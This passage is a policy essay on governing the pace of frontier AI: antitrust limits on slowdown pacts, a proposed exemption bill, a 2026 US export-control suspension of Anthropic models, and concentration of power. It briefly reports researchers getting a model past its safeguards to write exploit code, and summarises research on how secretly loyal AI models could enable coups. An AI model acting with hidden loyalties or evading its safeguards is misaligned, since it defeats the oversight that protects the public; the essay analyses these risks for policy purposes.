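Karpf (2026) makes a more careful objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and wants regulation, but doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast everyone goes, because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", presumably to reassure developers that they wouldn't lose out by being careful. But a company hoping to overtake Anthropic could read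 it as a threat.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading developer depends on which developers it slows. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and gains 40 points a year. A follower scores 60 but gains 50 points a year by imitating the leader.

| After two years | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Every company may gain 20 points a year | 140 | 100 | 40 |
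| Only the frontier may not rise by more than 20 points a year | 140 | 140 | none |

Limiting every company's rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage, as critics fear, but limiting only the frontier would let followers catch up. Those followers include Chinese developers, which is one reason American politicians might reject a frontier-only limit. The phrase "pacing the frontier" suggests this kind of limit, but a law would have to state that explicitly.

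In November Amodei moved from advocating an agreement between companies towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general pacing requirement and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits would first constrain the companies that use AI most heavily in their own research, which are probably the leaders. He also admits that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example "works better if you are the leading company". Anthropic therefore has both a principled and a commercial reason to want to stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell which is stronger.

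### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competitors can harm customers without shutting anyone out. They can agree to improve their products more slowly, which is much like price-fixing. In the earlier example, each frontier developer spends $40 billion a year to keep up with the others. If they all agreed to cut that by a quarter, each would save $10 billion a year, and customers would wait longer for better models.

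In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the biggest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperative research on a public problem, and they settled the case without admitting the accusation. This precedent gives officials good reason to look closely when competitors say they are working together for the public's benefit.

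A sincere safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. American courts judge many agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition, and safety isn't obviously one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that officials may trade competition for safety at all.

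A company can still slow down alone, but conditional promises are riskier. An article in Lawfare discusses a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". If its rivals reply that they will, a court might treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

Four consumers made that argument in a class action filed six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait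 for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, but they treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

One weakness of the suit is that executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and talks about safety may have covered testing rather than speed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released better models in November. The plaintiffs will need to show that customers got less than they would have without the alleged agreement.

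### The proposed exemption

Two months before the essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or assistance to counter listed security risks. These include theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms.

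The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if the companies first send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The Attorney General could still ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

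Information sharing is the easier part to defend. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American companies aren't working together against distillation by Chinese developers. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts, for example, could help every developer without affecting what any of them sells.

The bill's section on slowdowns has several gaps. Companies could begin a slowdown as soon as they had sent the notice, because the bill requires no approval or waiting period. The Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret, so a start-up might never learn that its larger rivals had made a deal. The exemption also has no expiry date.

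The sponsors' summary of the bill, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal. In the bill itself, that list restricts only information sharing. Suppose three leading developers cited biological risk and agreed not to sell API access to a company that was building a competing model. If sued, they would still have to prove their motives, but the explicit ban on boycotts wouldn't apply. Congress could fix this by extending the list to both kinds of cooperation.

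Political opinion has moved against a broad antitrust exemption. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. That month the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed their request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

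#### Talks without an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". They propose instead to structure safety talks under existing law until the federal government takes charge of the issue. Others also think companies can do a lot without new legislation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

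Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from officials. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" saying whether the department intends to sue. Several experts favoured this route, and one stressed that replies must be prompt. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that companies may avoid even joint testing that clearly helps because they fear antitrust action. A letter could remove much of that fear.

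But a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the September case, which consumers brought. Guidance should be enough for joint tests and warnings about attacks, where the risk of losing in court is small, but it is a poor basis for a slowdown that could cost customers billions of dollars.

Legislation is a better way to impose a slowdown. If Congress limits the pace of development, each company can comply without making a deal with its rivals. Small developers and customers can argue about the limit in public before it takes effect. Legislation takes longer, which is a serious drawback if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months. A temporary exemption might then be justified, but only if officials had to approve each agreement, publish its terms and let it lapse after a few months.

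### Which rules entrench the leaders?

Safety rules do not always increase market concentration. Disclosure laws with a high threshold do little harm to competition. Licences and slowdowns pose the greatest risks because they can keep a competitor's product off the market.

| Design choice | Likely to entrench | Unlikely to entrench |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The same duties for every developer | Full duties only above a high revenue or spending line |
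| Tests | Leading companies design them | A public body publishes its methods and hears from newcomers |
| Fees | The same sum for everyone | A share of revenue |
| Limits on progress | They hold followers back as much as leaders | They bind only at the frontier |
| Slowdown agreements | Companies settle the terms in private | Officials set public terms with an end date |

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. This would keep start-ups from waiting indefinitely, but it could also let a dangerous model through when the testers are busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Officials could also test a newcomer's first model before an established company's latest upgrade, since the newcomer has nothing else to sell.

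More money would shorten the queue. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. A levy of 0.1% on developers' revenue above $500 million would raise $67.5 million a year from Anthropic alone, while a company with $600 million in revenue would pay $100,000. If the levy paid for all official testing, a developer with revenue below $500 million could have its model tested for free.

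## Would tighter control put too much power in government hands?

An official who can block a dangerous model can also block a harmless one to punish its developer or win concessions. In June 2026, without a law written for the purpose, US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own.

### What happened in June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before their first outside partners got it, and officials would help choose those partners. The order says this doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental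 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country and including its own staff, could use either of two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even a good check would have been risky, because if 40 million users were foreign and it caught 99% of them, 400,000 people would still have had illegal access.

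The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI later agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The order looks like an overreaction on the public evidence, though the government never published its own.

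Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. It had also promised officials computing power for government tests and earlier access to its most capable models.

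OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials had asked for the staged release, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, now warned that restricting American models could make the country lose its lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. By 8 July the administration had dropped its objections to a general release. A White House official said this was not an approval because OpenAI had never needed one, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

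### Licensing without a statute

Lutnick used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. His department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to stop nearly all the world's population from using a product.

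Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country, but one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable is an export. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", but Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

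The department could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release of its technology, because users can distill it. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department plausibly has the authority, because some answers might be controlled technology if they help people build cyberweapons. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology. Legislators evidently thought existing law didn't cover it, which is good evidence against the department's position. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted export-control decisions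 from the usual court review of agencies. A challenger has to show that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the administration has created a licensing regime of the worst kind, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though Congress gave them none of these powers.

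The White House's claim that developers don't need permission has been hard to believe since July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, spoke to a House committee. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers will probably follow that path if they could otherwise lose their main product at short notice.

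Developers have released several stronger models since then, but outsiders can't tell whether officials first asked for changes or delays. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to say what was in it or who had seen it. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that by November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

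Keeping the review rules secret also helps incumbents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't design a model to pass a review without knowing the standard.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic before June. The company had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept limits, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work at about the same time.

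Courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

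The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Pentagon has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can alter its tools in the middle of a war. But every developer of a closed model has that ability, so officials could use the same reasoning against any of them. The Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier. Punishing Anthropic for its terms discourages other developers from setting their own.

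Some critics saw the June order as more retaliation against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order supported that view, but officials also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them, and dropped the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Officials seem more likely to have acted out of genuine alarm about hacking, made worse by mutual distrust. But if the government had published a finding, people could have judged its motives.

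### The danger of a single project

In June, Anthropic's customers could at least switch to another developer. They would have had no alternative if the government had already merged the leading developers into one project.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar (2024) considers how merging Western AGI projects into one would affect racing, security and power. A merger would end the race among Western developers but might intensify the one with China. The single project would have fewer sites to guard but would attract more determined spies. Hadshar finds the effect on power clearer, since one organisation would control the strongest systems with no rival to check it, and tentatively concludes that merging is a bad idea.

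In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how such control could end in a seizure of power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance that it stays secret rises to 82%. The first figure is too low, because real conspirators choose people they trust and frighten the rest, but a plot that needs fewer people is still more likely to stay secret.

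The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and that loyalty might carry over to the successors the model helped build. Or a small group could have sole use of a model that was far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A single state-backed project would almost guarantee such exclusive access. It would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because no outside organisation would have an equally strong model to help look for them.

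Having several developers protects better against abuse of power by a company than by a government. A chief executive who trained a model to be personally loyal would still face rivals with models nearly as good. But a government regulates all the developers in its territory, and in June one government restricted two of the three leading developers within a fortnight. Keeping the companies separate makes abuse harder to organise and hide, but they also need legal protection from the state.

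### Who checks the companies?

Supporters of public control reply that private control already has fewer checks. Voters can remove a government, judges can overrule it, and citizens can demand its documents. Nobody elected Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, and a company can usually refuse a customer without giving a reason. When Anthropic secretly gave some suspected competitors worse answers that same June, researchers could complain but had no legal right to make the company stop.

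Companies face some outside checks too. They can be sued, and California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks. Checks on a government work only if they apply to the decision in question. In June officials acted by secret letter under a law that limits court review, and they had no duty to explain themselves to Congress. For those 18 days, a foreign user of Fable had about as little recourse against the US government as Windsurf had against Anthropic in 2025.

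Public control is still the better starting point for the few decisions that could endanger everyone, because legislators can add any checks it lacks. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Safeguards against both dangers

| Safeguard | How it limits officials | How it limits companies | In place in June 2026? |
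|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | They can't change the standard to suit a particular company | They can't pass off a commercial refusal as a safety measure | No |
| Quick appeal to a court | A judge can reverse a bad order | Customers can challenge a refusal | No |
| Several independent overseers | One department can't act alone | They have more people to win over | No, Commerce acted without a review by other agencies |
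| Reports to legislators | Congress sees the evidence within days | Congress learns about unreleased models | No, House members had to write and ask |
| Strong models in several institutions | No leader has exclusive use of the best one | No chief executive does either | Partly, since other models stayed available |

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes versions of most of these safeguards. Officials would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. The government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and would send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse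 after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

The 30-day limit would not have affected an order that lasted 18 days. A court hearing within a week would have helped more. Judges could examine secret evidence in private, as they already do in surveillance cases, and officials could still act immediately in an emergency because the hearing would come afterwards.

Published criteria needn't reveal how to attack anything. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score near zero for added ability. But a public body should have the final say on the scale.

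Several overseers can reduce mistakes in both directions. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly judges one model in ten, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of models

If all three take orders from the same person, the figure goes back to 10%. The latest news about CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is therefore a bad sign. In November its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Giving the centre the power to make findings would add little protection unless Congress also protected its director from dismissal.

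Secret favouritism needs a separate rule. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the executive order lets officials help choose partners and sets no public standard for the choice. Congress could require officials to publish the list of partners, with narrow exceptions for security.

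Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend sharing powerful capabilities among institutions, so that courts, legislators and outside auditors could use AI as strong as the executive's. This doesn't require sharing the models' weights. A legislature could buy access to the same models the army uses, and use them to examine the army's systems.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after the Hugging Face break-in. A clear statutory power would be better than a stretched export rule, but only if it came with criteria for its use and a way to appeal. Without them, Congress would be making the June arrangement permanent.

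### Countries without frontier developers

Most of these safeguards would protect Americans best. Anthropic and the Commerce Department are both outside powers to people in Brazil or Britain, who can't vote in US elections. The Supreme Court also held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

Britain's experience shows how little influence even a close ally has over US decisions. Its AI Security Institute was one of several organisations that helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). British users still lost access to the model three days after its release. US officials later began restoring access to Mythos 5 with American organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

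A hospital outside the United States that uses Claude can sign a second contract with OpenAI in case Anthropic cuts it off. That contract gives it much less protection against the US government, which can restrict both companies at once. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would be a safer backup, but the hospital would need to test it in advance because it might have only hours to switch.

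In an allied partnership, the Netherlands and Taiwan could use their hold on chipmaking to negotiate for guaranteed notice and a say in any suspension. Countries without comparable leverage could buy computing power together and fund an open-weight model that they all keep. It wouldn't match frontier models, but their hospitals and tax offices would keep running if another letter from Washington cut off access to those models.
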